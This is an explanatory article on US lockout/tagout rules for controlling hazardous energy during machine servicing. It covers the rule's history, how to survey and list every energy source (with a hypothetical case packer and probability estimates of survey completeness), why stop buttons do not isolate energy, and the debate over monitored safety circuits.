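# Lockout/tagout and the identification of all hazardous energy sources

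## What lockout/tagout is and how it became law

Lockout/tagout is a safety procedure for people who repair, clean or adjust machines. Before they start, they cut the machine off from every energy source, fix a lock or warning tag at each cutoff point, and test that the machine is de-energized. The practice is older than the law, but US employers in general industry (roughly, everything except construction, farming and maritime work) have been legally required to use it since January 1990.

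A typical accident that lockout/tagout should prevent happened at a company called Arrow Vault on the morning of November 20, 1985. A worker lifted the grate on top of a concrete mixer and went inside to clean it. A coworker, meaning to turn on the air compressor, threw the mixer's switch instead. The paddles started and struck the man inside. It took 20 minutes to get him out, and he died that afternoon. These details come from *Employee killed when caught inside concrete mixer*, an accident summary by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that writes and enforces workplace safety rules. According to OSHA, the mixer had no individual disconnect or lockout mechanism, so nothing kept the switch from starting the paddles while the worker was inside.

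Workers still die this way. In March 2023, two employees of a concrete pipe manufacturer climbed into a mixer in Cantonment, Florida, to chip out hardened concrete with a hammer and chisel. One got out, but the mixer restarted with the other, who was 19, still inside, the Miami Herald reported.

### Locks, tags and the people they protect

The federal rule is OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, which lawyers and safety managers usually cite as 29 CFR 1910.147. Under the rule, lockout means putting a lock on an energy isolating device so that nobody can operate the machine until the lock is removed. An energy isolating device is a mechanical device that physically stops energy from getting through, such as a disconnect switch, a valve in a supply line or a block under a raised part. Push buttons and other control-circuit devices do not qualify.

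Tagout means fixing a warning tag to the same device in place of a lock. The tag carries a legend such as "Do Not Start" and identifies the person who attached it, but it does not physically hold the device in position. For that reason, the law requires employers to use a lock on any device that can take one, unless they can demonstrate that their tagout program protects workers equally well. If the device cannot take a lock, the employer must use tags. OSHA meant the number of such devices to shrink, so since January 2, 1990, anyone who installs a new machine, or carries out major repairs or modifications on an old one, has had to fit it with isolating devices that accept a lock.

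OSHA sorts the people around the machine by what they do. An authorized employee applies the lock or tag before servicing the machine, and nobody else may apply one. An affected employee operates the machine or works in the area where it is being serviced. Affected employees don't handle the locks, but the employer or the authorized employee must tell them before the locks go on and after they come off. A machine operator who takes on repair work covered by the rule becomes an authorized employee and needs the corresponding training. Anyone else who may pass through the area must at least learn not to try to restart a locked or tagged machine.

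Workers who service equipment are in the most danger. The Teamsters union's fact sheet *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout–LOTO)* puts their number at about three million, including craft workers, machine operators and laborers. The union, citing OSHA data, says the most accidents occur among people who run conveyors, printing presses and packaging equipment.

### The six steps

Paragraph (d) of the rule lays down a sequence that every employer's energy control procedure has to follow.

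1. Prepare. Before anyone turns the machine off, the authorized employee must know what types of energy it uses and how much of each, what harm that energy can do, and how to control it.
2. Shut down. An authorized or affected employee turns the machine off by its established procedure. The shutdown has to be orderly, because a bad stop can create hazards that were not there before.
3. Isolate. The worker physically locates every energy isolating device that the machine needs and operates it, so that the machine is cut off from its energy sources.
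4. Lock or tag. Authorized employees fix a lock or tag to each of those devices. A lock must hold the device in the safe or "off" position. A tag goes where the lock would have gone or, if it cannot be attached to the device at all, as close to it as is safe.
5. Deal with stored energy. Workers relieve, disconnect or restrain whatever energy is left in the machine, or make it safe in some other way. If it could build up again to a dangerous level, they must go on checking until the job is done or the possibility has gone.
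6. Verify. Before starting work, the authorized employee confirms that the machine is in fact isolated and de-energized.

The order of the steps is mandatory. A worker who has not found out which energy sources feed the machine cannot know which devices to look for in step 3. A lock applied before the switch is opened holds the switch closed. If someone drains a pressurized tank before locking its supply valve, a coworker can open the valve and refill the tank. Verification comes last because it tests all the earlier steps, and a test made before the locks are on can be out of date a minute later.

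OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), the notice that announced the rule, explains why the procedure continues after the second step, when the machine is already off. A stopped machine can still move if a compressed spring releases or the raised upper die of a punch press drops. Somebody can also start it, by reaching for the wrong control or because they find it idle and don't know why. OSHA thought this last accident was most likely on large or complex machines, where the person doing the work is out of sight of the controls.

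One death in the notice involved both problems. A man was partly inside an asphalt mixer, changing its paddles, when a coworker dusting the control room knocked a toggle switch. The mixer's door closed on the man's head. Nobody had de-energized the switches or shut off the compressed air that moved the door.

Leaving out a single step can be fatal. In May 1995, a 25-year-old laborer died while cleaning a mixer at a concrete-pipe plant in Tennessee. *Laborer Fatally Injured While Cleaning Concrete Mixer*, a report by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body that recommends standards to OSHA, describes the plant's routine. Workers were to shut off the power at a breaker box about 35 feet away, push the toggle switch next to the mixer to check that the power was off, and then climb in. The routine included isolation and a test, but nothing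 in it kept the breaker open once the worker was inside.

Locking out a machine without properly testing it is also unsafe. The 1989 notice includes a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of 833 workers hurt while servicing equipment, and two of them were injured after somebody had locked the equipment out. One lock was on the wrong power line, and in the other case someone had spliced a second line into the wiring beyond the lock. Testing the machine itself, as step 6 requires, could have exposed either fault.

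### From trade practice to federal rule

Industry had been locking out switches for years before any general law required it. The Manufacturing Chemists Association's guide to locking and tagging electrical switches dates from 1961, and by 1971 the National Safety Council had a revised data sheet on the same subject. In 1974 a speaker from the International Paper Company presented lockout and tagout practices at a pulp and paper conference. NIOSH's *Guidelines for Controlling Hazardous Energy During Maintenance and Servicing* (1983) cites all three.

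OSHA based its first general industry standards, issued in May 1971, on existing industry and federal standards, which covered lockout only for particular types of equipment, including cranes, woodworking machines, forging machines, textile and bakery equipment, and sawmills. Some clauses required that a machine be lockable but did not require anyone to lock it. For everything else, OSHA had to rely on the "general duty clause" of its founding statute. If an employer contested a citation under that clause, the agency had to prove that the hazard was recognized and was causing, or could cause, death or serious physical harm. OSHA itself reported limited success with this approach.

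Unions pushed for a general rule. In May 1979 the United Auto Workers petitioned OSHA for an emergency standard and attached summaries of cases in which 22 of its members had died since 1974. The union argued that electricity was no longer the only hazard, because modern machines also ran on hydraulic and pneumatic power and stored energy in springs, capacitors and suspended parts. OSHA declined to issue an emergency standard but began work on an ordinary one, and asked for public comment in June 1980. The comments did not settle whether locks or tags were better. Meanwhile, industry produced its own general standard, ANSI Z244.1. The American National Standards Institute published it in March 1982, and OSHA later used it as the main basis for its proposal.

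NIOSH published its guidelines in September 1983. Its researchers reviewed 300 accident descriptions from 14 sources and identified 59 accidents that better energy control might have prevented. In 27 of them, workers had started the job without trying to control the energy. Another 25 resulted from accidental activation by the victim or someone else. In six cases, people had tried to isolate the machine but done it inadequately, and in one they had left residual energy in it. These figures can't be read as rates, because NIOSH chose the cases to illustrate the problem. It had also looked for proper statistics, but found that most accident records described the injury in more detail than the cause.

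The procedure that NIOSH recommended is close to the later rule: identify the energy sources, isolate them, deal with any energy that remains, secure the controls and verify. It was less strict about how to secure them. An employer could use a lock, use a tag if only trained people had access to the controls, or post a qualified person there for the length of the job. NIOSH also accepted work on energized equipment if the employer had identified every hazard and could demonstrate control over it. This latitude is understandable, because NIOSH had found no statistical evidence that one method of control worked better than another. OSHA took a firmer position six years later by preferring locks.

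The guidelines also describe practice abroad at the time. In Canada, Alberta barred repair work until workers had secured the machine against accidental movement or locked its power controls, with a tag naming the worker responsible. Britain's code of practice relied on a written "permit to work" that listed the hazards, the precautions and who was responsible for them. A German draft called for employers to prevent unexpected movement by some adequate means but did not require them to verify the result.

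OSHA published its proposed rule in April 1988, held hearings in Washington and Houston that autumn, and issued the final rule on September 1, 1989, expecting it to prevent about 122 deaths a year. It based its case partly on the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, in which 78 percent of the injured workers had not turned the equipment off before starting the task. The final rule gave October 31 as its start date, but a November notice gave January 2, 1990, according to ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers. OSHA made corrections in 1990, published a supplementary statement of its reasons in 1993 and announced a review of the rule in 2000. That review led to *The Control of Hazardous Energy* (2008), a manual that replaced the guidance OSHA inspectors had used since 1990.

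### What the rule covers and what it leaves out

The rule applies to servicing and maintenance during which a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy and hurt someone. OSHA reads "servicing" to include setting up, inspecting, lubricating, cleaning and clearing jams, as well as repair.

The rule does not cover construction, agriculture, maritime work, oil and gas well drilling and servicing, or installations under the exclusive control of electric utilities for generating and distributing power. It also excludes electrical hazards from work on or near conductors in ordinary premises, which have their own chapter of the regulations. Other rules cover most of the excluded work. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)*, a web page that indexes the standards, lists separate provisions for power generation, circuits on construction sites and conveyors in cargo handling.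 States that run their own safety programs must have standards at least as effective as the federal ones, and some are stricter.

The exclusion for normal production takes the most judgment to apply. During normal production, separate rules on machine guards protect the operator. Lockout applies when a worker has to remove or bypass a guard, or put any part of the body where the machine works on the material or into a danger zone around it. In OSHA's example of a table saw, an operator who adjusts the workpiece with the guard in place is doing normal production work. If a piece of wood jams against the blade and the operator has to remove the guard to reach it, that is servicing, even in the middle of a shift.

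Minor tool changes and adjustments can go ahead without lockout if they are routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if the employer uses alternative methods that protect the worker effectively. Cord-and-plug equipment is also exempt if unplugging it controls the hazard and the person doing the work keeps exclusive control of the plug.

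## Finding and listing every energy source

An authorized employee can lock out only the energy sources that somebody has already found. A machine with one cable takes only a glance to check, but a production machine needs a survey of everything that can move, heat, pressurize or electrify it. The employer must then use the results to write an energy control procedure. The flow diagram that OSHA gives its inspectors starts with a hazard analysis of the machine, before the written procedure, training and lockout.

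### Why the survey looks for energy

Listing energy sources, rather than dangerous parts or past accidents, fits a theory of injury from the 1960s. In 1961 the psychologist James J. Gibson argued that only an exchange of energy can injure a living body. Falls, burns and electric shocks all injure people by delivering energy in a form or amount that the body cannot absorb. William Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the federal highway safety agency, developed the idea and extended it to injuries in which something interferes with the body's own use of energy, as in drowning or suffocation.

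In 1973 Haddon set out ten strategies for reducing harm, which roughly follow the energy from its origin to the victim. The first is to avoid building up the energy, later ones include preventing its release and putting a barrier in its way, and the last is to treat the injured. Lockout uses several of these strategies. For example, a locked valve prevents release, and draining a tank reduces the amount of energy that could hurt someone.

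For physical injuries, the theory is close to true by definition, so it is hard to imagine an accident that would disprove it. It is useful because there are only so many types of energy, and a surveyor can check a machine for each in turn. *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (Uddin, Albert and colleagues, 2020) used a version of Haddon's scheme with ten types: gravity, motion, mechanical, electrical, pressure, temperature, chemical, biological, radiation and sound. However, an infection is hard to describe as a release of energy, and the scheme does not cover stress or conflict at work.

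### From survey to written procedure

The *Hazard Analysis Procedure* (2026) from SLAC, a US national laboratory in California that runs particle accelerators, describes a detailed survey method. A worker who knows the equipment reviews the planned job, identifies every energy source by type and compares the size of each with a table of thresholds. The worker then goes through each task separately, including setup, cleaning, troubleshooting and programming, because a source that is harmless during one task may be within reach during another.

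SLAC requires lockout for sources of 50 volts or more that can deliver at least 5 milliamps, lower-voltage sources that can deliver 1,000 watts, stored electrical energy above 10 joules, and liquids and gases hotter than 125°F. It sets no general threshold for moving parts, raised parts, compressed air, hydraulic fluid or chemicals, so the worker has to judge each situation.

Equipment below 50 volts can still be hazardous. OSHA tells its inspectors that lockout applies at any voltage if there is enough energy to injure someone, and that the 50-volt limit comes from separate rules on electric shock. Low-voltage industrial batteries have exploded during maintenance because workers had not properly isolated them. Vehicle wiring has caused burns, and other low-voltage equipment has ignited clouds of flammable vapor.

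Energy sources can also be more dangerous in combination. SLAC gives the example of a worker on a ladder near a compressed-air line. A sudden burst of air that might be harmless at ground level could startle the worker into falling. The survey therefore ends with a check of the surroundings.

The surveyor needs both the drawings and a walk around the machine to find every energy source. The drawings show hidden cables and pipes, such as those inside walls and under floors. The walk reveals anything fitters have added since the last drawing. The surveyor needs to explain every difference between the two. If a valve on the drawing is missing from the pipe, it may have moved. Any hose that is not on the drawing needs to be traced to its source.

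SLAC's *General Requirements* (2026) makes departments responsible for keeping their drawings accurate. A department without current drawings must give workers an equally effective way to locate and isolate every source. If a worker doubts a drawing, the supervisor must deal with the concern before the lockout goes ahead. On complex jobs, each worker may also walk to the isolation points and check them before starting.

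Next, the surveyor traces each cable or pipe from the motor, cylinder or heater it feeds back to a lockable device that shuts it off, and looks for anything that joins the line between that device and the machine. Tracing can find faults like the one in OSHA's 1989 evidence, where a spliced line bypassed the lock.

Some energy sources, such as raised weights and springs, have no supply line leading to them. Energy can also come from a nearby machine. In a system with several fans, air from the running fans can turn one that workers have locked out, so SLAC requires workers to lock out every fan or physically block the one they are working on.

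For each source, the surveyor records the type, magnitude and isolation point. Magnitude affects the choice of hardware. SLAC, for instance, requires two valves instead of one if the operating temperature is above 200°F or the pressure is above 500 pounds per square inch (psi). The surveyor then labels the isolation point with the name used in the procedure, which saves time and prevents mistakes later. At SLAC, the leader of a group lockout has to locate every device in the plan before putting it in the safe position.

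The written procedure turns the list of energy sources into instructions. OSHA requires it to state its intended use and give specific steps for shutting down, isolating, blocking and securing the machine. It must also cover how workers place, remove and transfer locks or tags, who is responsible for them, and how to test that the controls have worked. An instruction such as "isolate all energy sources" would not be enough, because the worker would have to repeat the survey to find them.

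SLAC's *Quick Start Summary* (2026) and the chapter that follows it make an "equipment custodian" responsible for keeping the procedure up to date. The custodian must understand all of the machine's energy sources and isolation points. When a worker inspects a procedure and returns it with corrections, the custodian updates it and resolves any discrepancy with that worker. OSHA requires employers to retrain workers when a change to a machine creates a new hazard or when the procedure changes.

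### Example: a case packer

A case packer folds flat cardboard into boxes, fills them with products and glues them shut. The one below is hypothetical, with plausible figures. To clear a jam, an operator might turn off the main switch on the control cabinet, see the lights go out and conclude that the machine is de-energized. A full survey would find seven energy sources.

| Source | Type and size | How to isolate or secure it | Why a surveyor might miss it |
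|---|---|---|---|
| Main supply | Electrical, 480 volts | Disconnect switch on the control cabinet | Unlikely to be missed |
| Compressed air | Pneumatic, 90 psi | Valve where the air line enters the frame | The cylinders are still and silent when the machine stops |
| Hot-glue unit | Electrical, 240 volts; glue at 350°F, under pressure | Its own disconnect switch on the wall | Another manufacturer supplied it, with separate drawings |
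| Raised platform | Gravity, 200 kg up to 1 m above its stop | Steel pin through the frame | No cable or pipe leads to the weight |
| Springs in the folding arms | Mechanical, about 70 pounds of force each | Pin that holds each arm, or controlled release | Covers hide them |
| Capacitors in the motor drive | Electrical, about 680 volts DC | None of their own; the cabinet switch only stops them recharging | The drive's display goes dark when the power is off |
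| Conveyors on either side | Electrical and mechanical, 480 volts each | One disconnect switch per conveyor, on other panels | The packer's drawings end at its own frame |

The number of locks needed differs from the number of sources. The two conveyors are listed in one row, but each needs its own lock. The capacitors have no isolating device and must discharge instead. The glue unit has three types of energy, and its glue stays hot long after the power is off.

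The surveyor could not judge the danger of the air supply by its pressure alone. SLAC does not normally require lockout for work on ordinary compressed-air lines at up to 150 psi if workers wear normal protective equipment. The packer's air is at a lower pressure, but it drives cylinders that can crush a hand.

The order of the steps also matters. If the air cylinders hold up the platform, draining the air first will drop it. The procedure must therefore put pinning the platform before closing and draining the air line. Under SLAC's rules, a lockout is "complex" if it requires a particular sequence, has several energy sources or has several disconnects. A complex lockout needs a detailed written plan, a permit and a named lead worker.

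A single change to the machine can make the list wrong. If the plant mounts a label printer on the packer and powers it from the nearest lighting circuit, the machine has an eighth energy source. None of the existing locks controls it, and nobody who follows the old procedure will find it.

### When OSHA does not require a written procedure

Some machines are so simple that a written procedure would add little. OSHA lets an employer do without one for a particular machine if all eight of these conditions hold:

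1. After shutdown, the machine has no stored or residual energy that could endanger employees, and no such energy can reaccumulate.
2. It has a single energy source, which workers can readily identify and isolate.
3. Isolating and locking out that source completely de-energizes and deactivates the machine.
4. Workers isolate the machine from that source and lock it out during servicing.
5. A single lock is enough.
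6. The authorized employee doing the work has exclusive control of the lock.
7. The work creates no hazards for other employees.
8. The employer, while using this exception, has had no accidents in which the machine unexpectedly started or regained energy during servicing.

A short, level conveyor with one motor and one disconnect switch might qualify for the exception. The case packer does not, because it has several energy sources, needs several locks and retains energy in its capacitors, springs and platform. Michigan State University's *Partial Exception Worksheet* lists the conditions as yes-or-no questions, and a single "no" rules out the exception.

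The exception removes only the requirement to write the procedure down. The employer still needs a procedure, and workers still have to lock the machine out. If inspectors find no written procedure, OSHA has them check the eight conditions and record the results in the case file. The employer also still has to do the survey, since someone must look for other energy sources before claiming that there is only one.

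Unlike the others, the last condition depends on the employer's record rather than on the machine. An employer loses the exception after an accident, but a clean record is weak evidence that the machine is simple. A machine that workers service twice a year could have a hidden second energy source for a long time before it hurt anybody. SLAC is stricter than OSHA and requires a written plan even for a lockout with one source and no stored energy, although one plan can cover several pieces of equipment.

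### How many hazards people find

The experiments on this question come mostly from construction and count hazards of all kinds, including falls, not just the energy sources of one machine. Their results can't be used as error rates for lockout surveys, but they show how people search for hazards and whether prompts help.

Alex Albert, Matthew Hallowell and Brian Kleiner worked on a series of field trials for the Construction Industry Institute, a research body at the University of Texas at Austin. The institute's *Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition* (2013) describes trials with 18 crews at six sites. Most of the crews were in building trades, but one was a maintenance crew at an oil-additives plant and two were crews of millwrights, who install and repair machinery, at a detergent factory.

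Before each four-hour work period, the researchers noted which hazards the crew identified in its planning meeting. A panel of two safety managers and one researcher then watched the work and recorded the hazards the crew encountered. The crew's score was the number of hazards it had identified divided by the total.

Each site had three crews and 16 work periods. The first crew received a new tool for finding hazards after six periods, the second after eight, and the third after ten. This staggered design is called multiple baseline testing. If each crew improves just when it receives the tool, a change in the weather or a new site manager is unlikely to be the cause.

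The researchers built three tools around the ten energy types and tried each at two sites. One was a guide for scoring the quality of planning meetings. Another was a computer simulation of a job site in which workers searched for hazards and received feedback. The last was a magnetic board with symbols for the energy types, which the crew could update during the job.

Before receiving a tool, the crews identified an average of 45 percent of hazards, with a range of 29 to 57 percent. Afterwards they averaged 71 percent, with a range of 53 to 83 percent. The maintenance crew rose from 56 to 76 percent, and the two millwright crews rose from 45 to 74 percent and from 56 to 80 percent. Crews with the board kept finding hazards after work began but before they were exposed to them, and reached 78 to 87 percent.

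Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2013), in *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics*, reported the results for the meeting guide separately. The guide's six crews began at an average of 38 percent and gained a weighted average of 31 percentage points. The simple average gain was 25 points.

All 18 crews made large improvements. These can't all be attributed to the energy prompts, because each tool combined the prompts with something else, such as feedback, goal-setting or practice. The trials also did not measure injuries, and they lasted only about two weeks at each site, which is too short to show whether crews kept up the habit.

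A smaller experiment comes closer to testing the prompts alone. In *Measuring the effectiveness of pedagogical innovations using multiple baseline testing*, Albert and Hallowell (2013) gave two groups of students visual cues and a mnemonic, with some training in how to use them. They fitted separate lines to each group's scores before and after the change, and compared the two lines at the moment of the change. In one group, the old trend predicted 40 percent on the next test and the new line gave 55 percent. The other group gained 18 points, and the combined estimate was 17.6 points. Prompts by energy type do seem to help, though this gain was smaller than those in the field. Students and working crews differ in too many ways to conclude that the extra features of the field tools explain the difference.

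Unaided workers miss some types of energy more often than others. Uddin and colleagues used 16 photographs of construction work in which 17 safety professionals had already listed the hazards. They showed two of the photographs, chosen at random, to each of 287 workers from 57 workplaces, and the workers reported every hazard they could find.

| Energy type | Hazards in the photographs | Average share of workers who found each hazard |
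|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 46 | Over 60% |
| Electrical | 9 | 44% |
| Temperature | 10 | Over 42% |
| Motion | 27 | Over 42% |
| Pressure | 5 | About 15% |
| Chemical | 13 | About 8% |
| Radiation | 5 | About 5% |

The low figure for pressure matters for machines like the case packer, which runs partly on compressed air. But it rests on only five hazards, and photographs don't convey sound or vibration. The study also leaves out mechanical hazards, such as springs and rotating parts, because the photographs contained only two of them. *The Energy Wheel*, an article in the trade magazine Electrical Contractor on a later version of Hallowell's prompts, gives a likely reason for the pattern. Gravity and motion are easy to see, while mechanical, pressure and chemical hazards take more mental effort and time to identify.

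Prompts can also narrow a worker's search. Uddin and colleagues cite earlier research in which workers using safety checklists looked only for the hazards on the list. A prompt such as "pressure" is broad enough to leave workers some searching to do. A finished lockout procedure is much more specific, and a worker who has checked off every source on it has little reason to look for others.

### How anyone can know that the list is complete

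In the experiments, a panel of experts supplied the correct answers, but a surveyor in a factory has none to check against. Even the panels' totals may be too low, because they omit any hazard that both the crew and the panel overlooked.

Simple arithmetic shows why completeness is hard. Suppose a surveyor has a 95 percent chance of finding each of the case packer's seven sources, and that finding one makes no difference to the chance of finding another. The chance of finding all seven is 0.95 multiplied by itself seven times:

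0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

If a surveyor has a 95 percent chance of finding each energy source, about three in ten lists will lack at least one source when there are seven to find. With 20 sources, the chance of a complete list falls to 36 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of listing all seven, the surveyor would need about a 99.3 percent chance of finding each one.

The 95 percent is an assumption and may be too high. The construction crews averaged 71 percent even with prompts, although they worked from a short meeting rather than from drawings and a slow walk around one machine. Some sources are also probably harder to find than others. If six of them each have a 95 percent chance of being found and the seventh, perhaps a spring behind a cover, has a 50 percent chance, a single survey would find all seven 37 percent of the time.

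A second survey helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If two surveyors each find 95 percent of sources, the chance that both miss a particular one is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. The chance of listing all seven sources rises from 70 percent with one surveyor to 98 percent with two. In the harder case with the hidden spring, it rises from 37 to 74 percent.

Much of this benefit disappears if the surveyors make the same mistakes. Suppose that whenever the first surveyor misses a source, the second has a 50 percent chance of missing it too, perhaps because both relied on the same outdated drawing. The combined list is then complete 84 percent of the time. If the second surveyor merely signs the first's list, the figure stays at 70 percent.

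A useful second survey has to differ from the first. The second surveyor should work without seeing the first list and, if possible, come from another trade, since an electrician and a mechanic will tend to notice different things. The two can also start from opposite ends, with one following each supply from the building to the machine and the other working back from the moving and heated parts. They compare lists only when both have finished, then trace every item that appears on only one list.

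Comparing two surveyors' lists also helps estimate how many sources both have missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one surveyor finds six sources and the other finds five, with four in common, they have found seven between them. The estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 4, or 7.5, so they should probably look again. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, and it will be too low if some sources are hard for both people to find. Two identical lists are reassuring only if the surveyors worked separately.

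OSHA's rule does not require an independent second survey. The closest requirement is a periodic inspection of each energy control procedure, at least once a year. An authorized employee who does not use the procedure must inspect it, and the employer must correct any problems. OSHA expects the inspection to check whether workers follow the steps and know their responsibilities, and whether the procedure protects them adequately.

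A good inspector working from the existing procedure could discover a missing energy source, but it is easier to notice that a valve has moved than that a supply was never listed. SLAC's procedures have both a preparer and a reviewer, so a second person can object before anyone relies on the list. However, a reviewer who doesn't go back to the machine may miss the same sources the preparer did.

Verifying isolation just before work begins is the last chance to catch a missing source, though it works better for some sources than for others. Pressing the packer's start button might reveal an unlisted electrical supply, but a raised platform would stay in place until someone released whatever was holding it up.

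## Why a stop button does not count as isolation

Once a surveyor has listed a machine's energy sources, workers need a device that physically cuts off each one. On most industrial machines, a stop button switches only a small signal current and leaves the full supply connected. It is easy to mistake for an isolating device because it is within reach and pressing it stops the machine.

In a conveyor system with a 480-volt motor, for example, the current passes through a disconnect switch and then through a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that an electromagnet holds closed. The start and stop buttons are on a separate low-voltage circuit that powers the electromagnet. Pressing stop cuts the current to the electromagnet, a spring pulls the contactor open and the motor stops. The supply side of the contactor is still at 480 volts, and anything that sends current to the electromagnet will restart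 the motor. Opening the disconnect switch puts an air gap between the supply and everything beyond it, so no signal in the control circuit can run the motor.

The same applies to compressed air. On the case packer described earlier, a worker can close and lock the hand valve where the air line enters the frame. An electrical signal opens and closes the valves that move the cylinders, so they are control-circuit devices, and the air behind them stays at 90 psi when the machine stops.

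Under OSHA's definition, an energy isolating device must physically stop the energy, which rules out push buttons, selector switches and similar control-circuit devices. A hand-operated switch can qualify if it disconnects all the ungrounded supply wires and its poles cannot be operated separately. If they could, someone might disconnect two of the three live wires on an industrial supply and leave the third connected.

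Workers can't always tell a control device from an energy-isolating device by looking. A selector switch turned to "off" may closely resemble a disconnect switch. J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices*, an article from a safety-compliance publisher, warns that a machine's power switch typically interrupts only a control circuit. The surveyor has to trace the wiring to find out what a switch interrupts.

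### How a control circuit can fail

In 1989 OSHA rejected control-circuit devices as a means of isolation out of concern that they could fail because of faulty components, program errors, magnetic interference, electrical surges, or improper use or maintenance.

Welded contacts are one such component fault. When a contactor switches a heavy current, the heat can fuse its contacts together so that the spring can no longer separate them. If this happens in a conveyor's only contactor, the motor keeps running after someone presses stop, so the worker can tell that something is wrong. A weld elsewhere in the circuit can be harder to notice. Suppose a packing machine is idle until a sensor detects the next box. A worker presses stop, but the stop relay has welded closed. The machine looks off, but it will start if the worker's arm passes the sensor.

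A short circuit can bypass the buttons. If vibration wears through the insulation on two control wires and they touch, current may reach the contactor's electromagnet without passing through the stop button.

On many newer machines, the stop button is connected to a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that runs the machine, so the button's effect depends on the program. For example, a programmer who adds an automatic restart after power cuts might forget to make it check whether someone pressed stop during the outage.

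A machine can also start while its control circuit is working as designed, and more reliable components would not prevent this. A large machine may have several start buttons, and a control room, a timer or a neighboring machine may be able to start it too. OSHA described several deaths from such starts in its 1989 notice. A worker was cleaning scrap from under a large shear when a coworker hit the button that brought down the blade. A trainee was reaching into a flour mixer when somebody operated the wrong switch. A man setting up a vacuum-forming machine leaned over the press and hit the starting switch himself.

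### Emergency stops

An emergency stop is for stopping a running machine that is about to hurt someone. Anyone nearby can press it, and it has to work at once. Lockout is for planned work. An authorized employee applies a lock before reaching into the machine, and the lock stays on until that person removes it.

Most emergency stops work through a control circuit, so they can fail in the ways described above. They also don't let the worker prevent a restart. The button usually stays in after someone presses it, but a coworker can twist it out and restart the machine, and nothing on the button shows that somebody is inside.

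An emergency stop may also leave some energy on by design. Designers often keep power on brakes, clamps or lifting magnets, because cutting it would drop the load. On the case packer, the emergency stop might halt the folding arms but leave the glue hot and the conveyors on either side running.

A padlock on the stop button keeps a coworker from resetting it, but a short circuit or a program error could still start the motor. Some small machines have a red-and-yellow main switch that serves as both emergency stop and disconnect. That switch can count as an isolating device because its handle physically disconnects the power supply.

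### When the rule allows work without lockout

OSHA's exception for minor servicing lets employers use alternative methods instead of lockout. In its guidance, OSHA accepts special tools, interlocked guards, and control switches that only the person doing the work can operate. A control-circuit device may be enough only under this exception, and the employer must be able to show that it protects the worker.

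The work must also be routine, repetitive and integral to production. On the case packer, wiping a glue nozzle every hour with a long-handled tool could qualify. Replacing a broken folding arm would not, because it is a repair and the worker has to reach well inside the machine. Clearing a jam that happens once a month is hard to call routine, even if it takes only a minute.

OSHA gives the borderline example of a machine that wraps packages in plastic. The blade that cuts the plastic needs frequent cleaning, and the machine has to stop each time, so the job could count as either production or servicing. OSHA says the worker needs protection in both cases. Guards and special tools must keep hands away from the blade if the job is production, and the lockout rule applies if it is servicing that exposes the worker to the blade.

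Cord-and-plug equipment is an exception because pulling out the plug physically disconnects the machine, much as opening a disconnect switch does, and the worker can see that the plug is out. The remaining danger is that somebody will plug it back in, so the worker needs exclusive control of the plug. Under OSHA's 2008 manual, that means holding the plug, keeping it within arm's reach and in sight, or putting a lock or tag on it. A plug-in machine with a compressed-air line does not qualify for the exception if the air could still move it.

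OSHA also exempts hot taps, in which welders add a connection to a pressurized pipeline. The employer must show that service has to continue, that a shutdown is impractical, and that documented procedures and special equipment protect the workers.

### The case for monitored safety circuits

Many employers and engineers want to use alternative methods for much more than minor servicing. They argue that the 1989 rule treats a modern safety circuit like an ordinary stop button.

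In an ordinary circuit, one bad contact can keep the machine running. A safety circuit typically has two contactors in series, so if one welds shut, the other still stops the motor. A monitoring relay checks that both have opened and, if one hasn't, blocks the next start until someone repairs the fault. The switch on the guard gate also has two separate channels, and the relay stops the machine if their signals differ.

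The international standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions like this one into five performance levels, based on the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect anybody, so a fault that only stops the machine does not count.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between failures if the machine never stops |
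|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

In April 2016, OSHA accepted one such system when it granted Nucor Steel Connecticut a variance, or formal permission to depart from the rule, for workers who had to grind the rolls on a rolling mill. OSHA describes a "trapped key" system that prevents anyone from restarting the machine without a particular key. The workers kept the key in a group lockbox during the job, and safety relays monitored the circuit. OSHA concluded that a welded contact or a relay error would not cause a critical failure without alerting the workers, who could also check the system by trying to start the machine. It judged the system as effective as full lockout, but only for that task.

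Supporters also argue that full lockout is slow and that workers skip slow procedures. Melissa Peters, a lawyer at the employment firm Ogletree Deakins, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the rule was "frozen in 1989 technology." According to the regulatory news publisher 3E, Peters said many serious incidents happen during quick jobs such as clearing jams, when workers feel pressure not to shut down the whole system. Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Lockout/Tagout Violations Persist Despite Clear OSHA Standards* (2026) also warns that production pressure can undermine lockout, even in workplaces that comply with the rule.

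A rough calculation supports this argument. If workers reach into a machine 20 times a day, 250 days a year, and skip lockout once in every hundred entries, they will make 50 unprotected entries a year. If they rely instead on an interlocked gate with a level d circuit, and the machine runs 4,000 hours a year, the circuit would average at most 0.004 dangerous failures a year. Even if each failure went unnoticed for a five-day week, or 100 entries, the average would be 0.4 unprotected entries a year. The skipping rate is invented, and the comparison assumes that the gate controls all the hazardous energy and that nobody defeats it.

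In 2014, the committee that writes ANSI Z244.1, the industry standard on lockout, pointed out that a machine may need energy to perform the task or to stay in a safe state, and that repeatedly operating an isolating device can itself increase risk. OSHA's list of claimed benefits also includes less downtime, workers' greater willingness to use the devices, and no need to clear the programming on computer-controlled machines.

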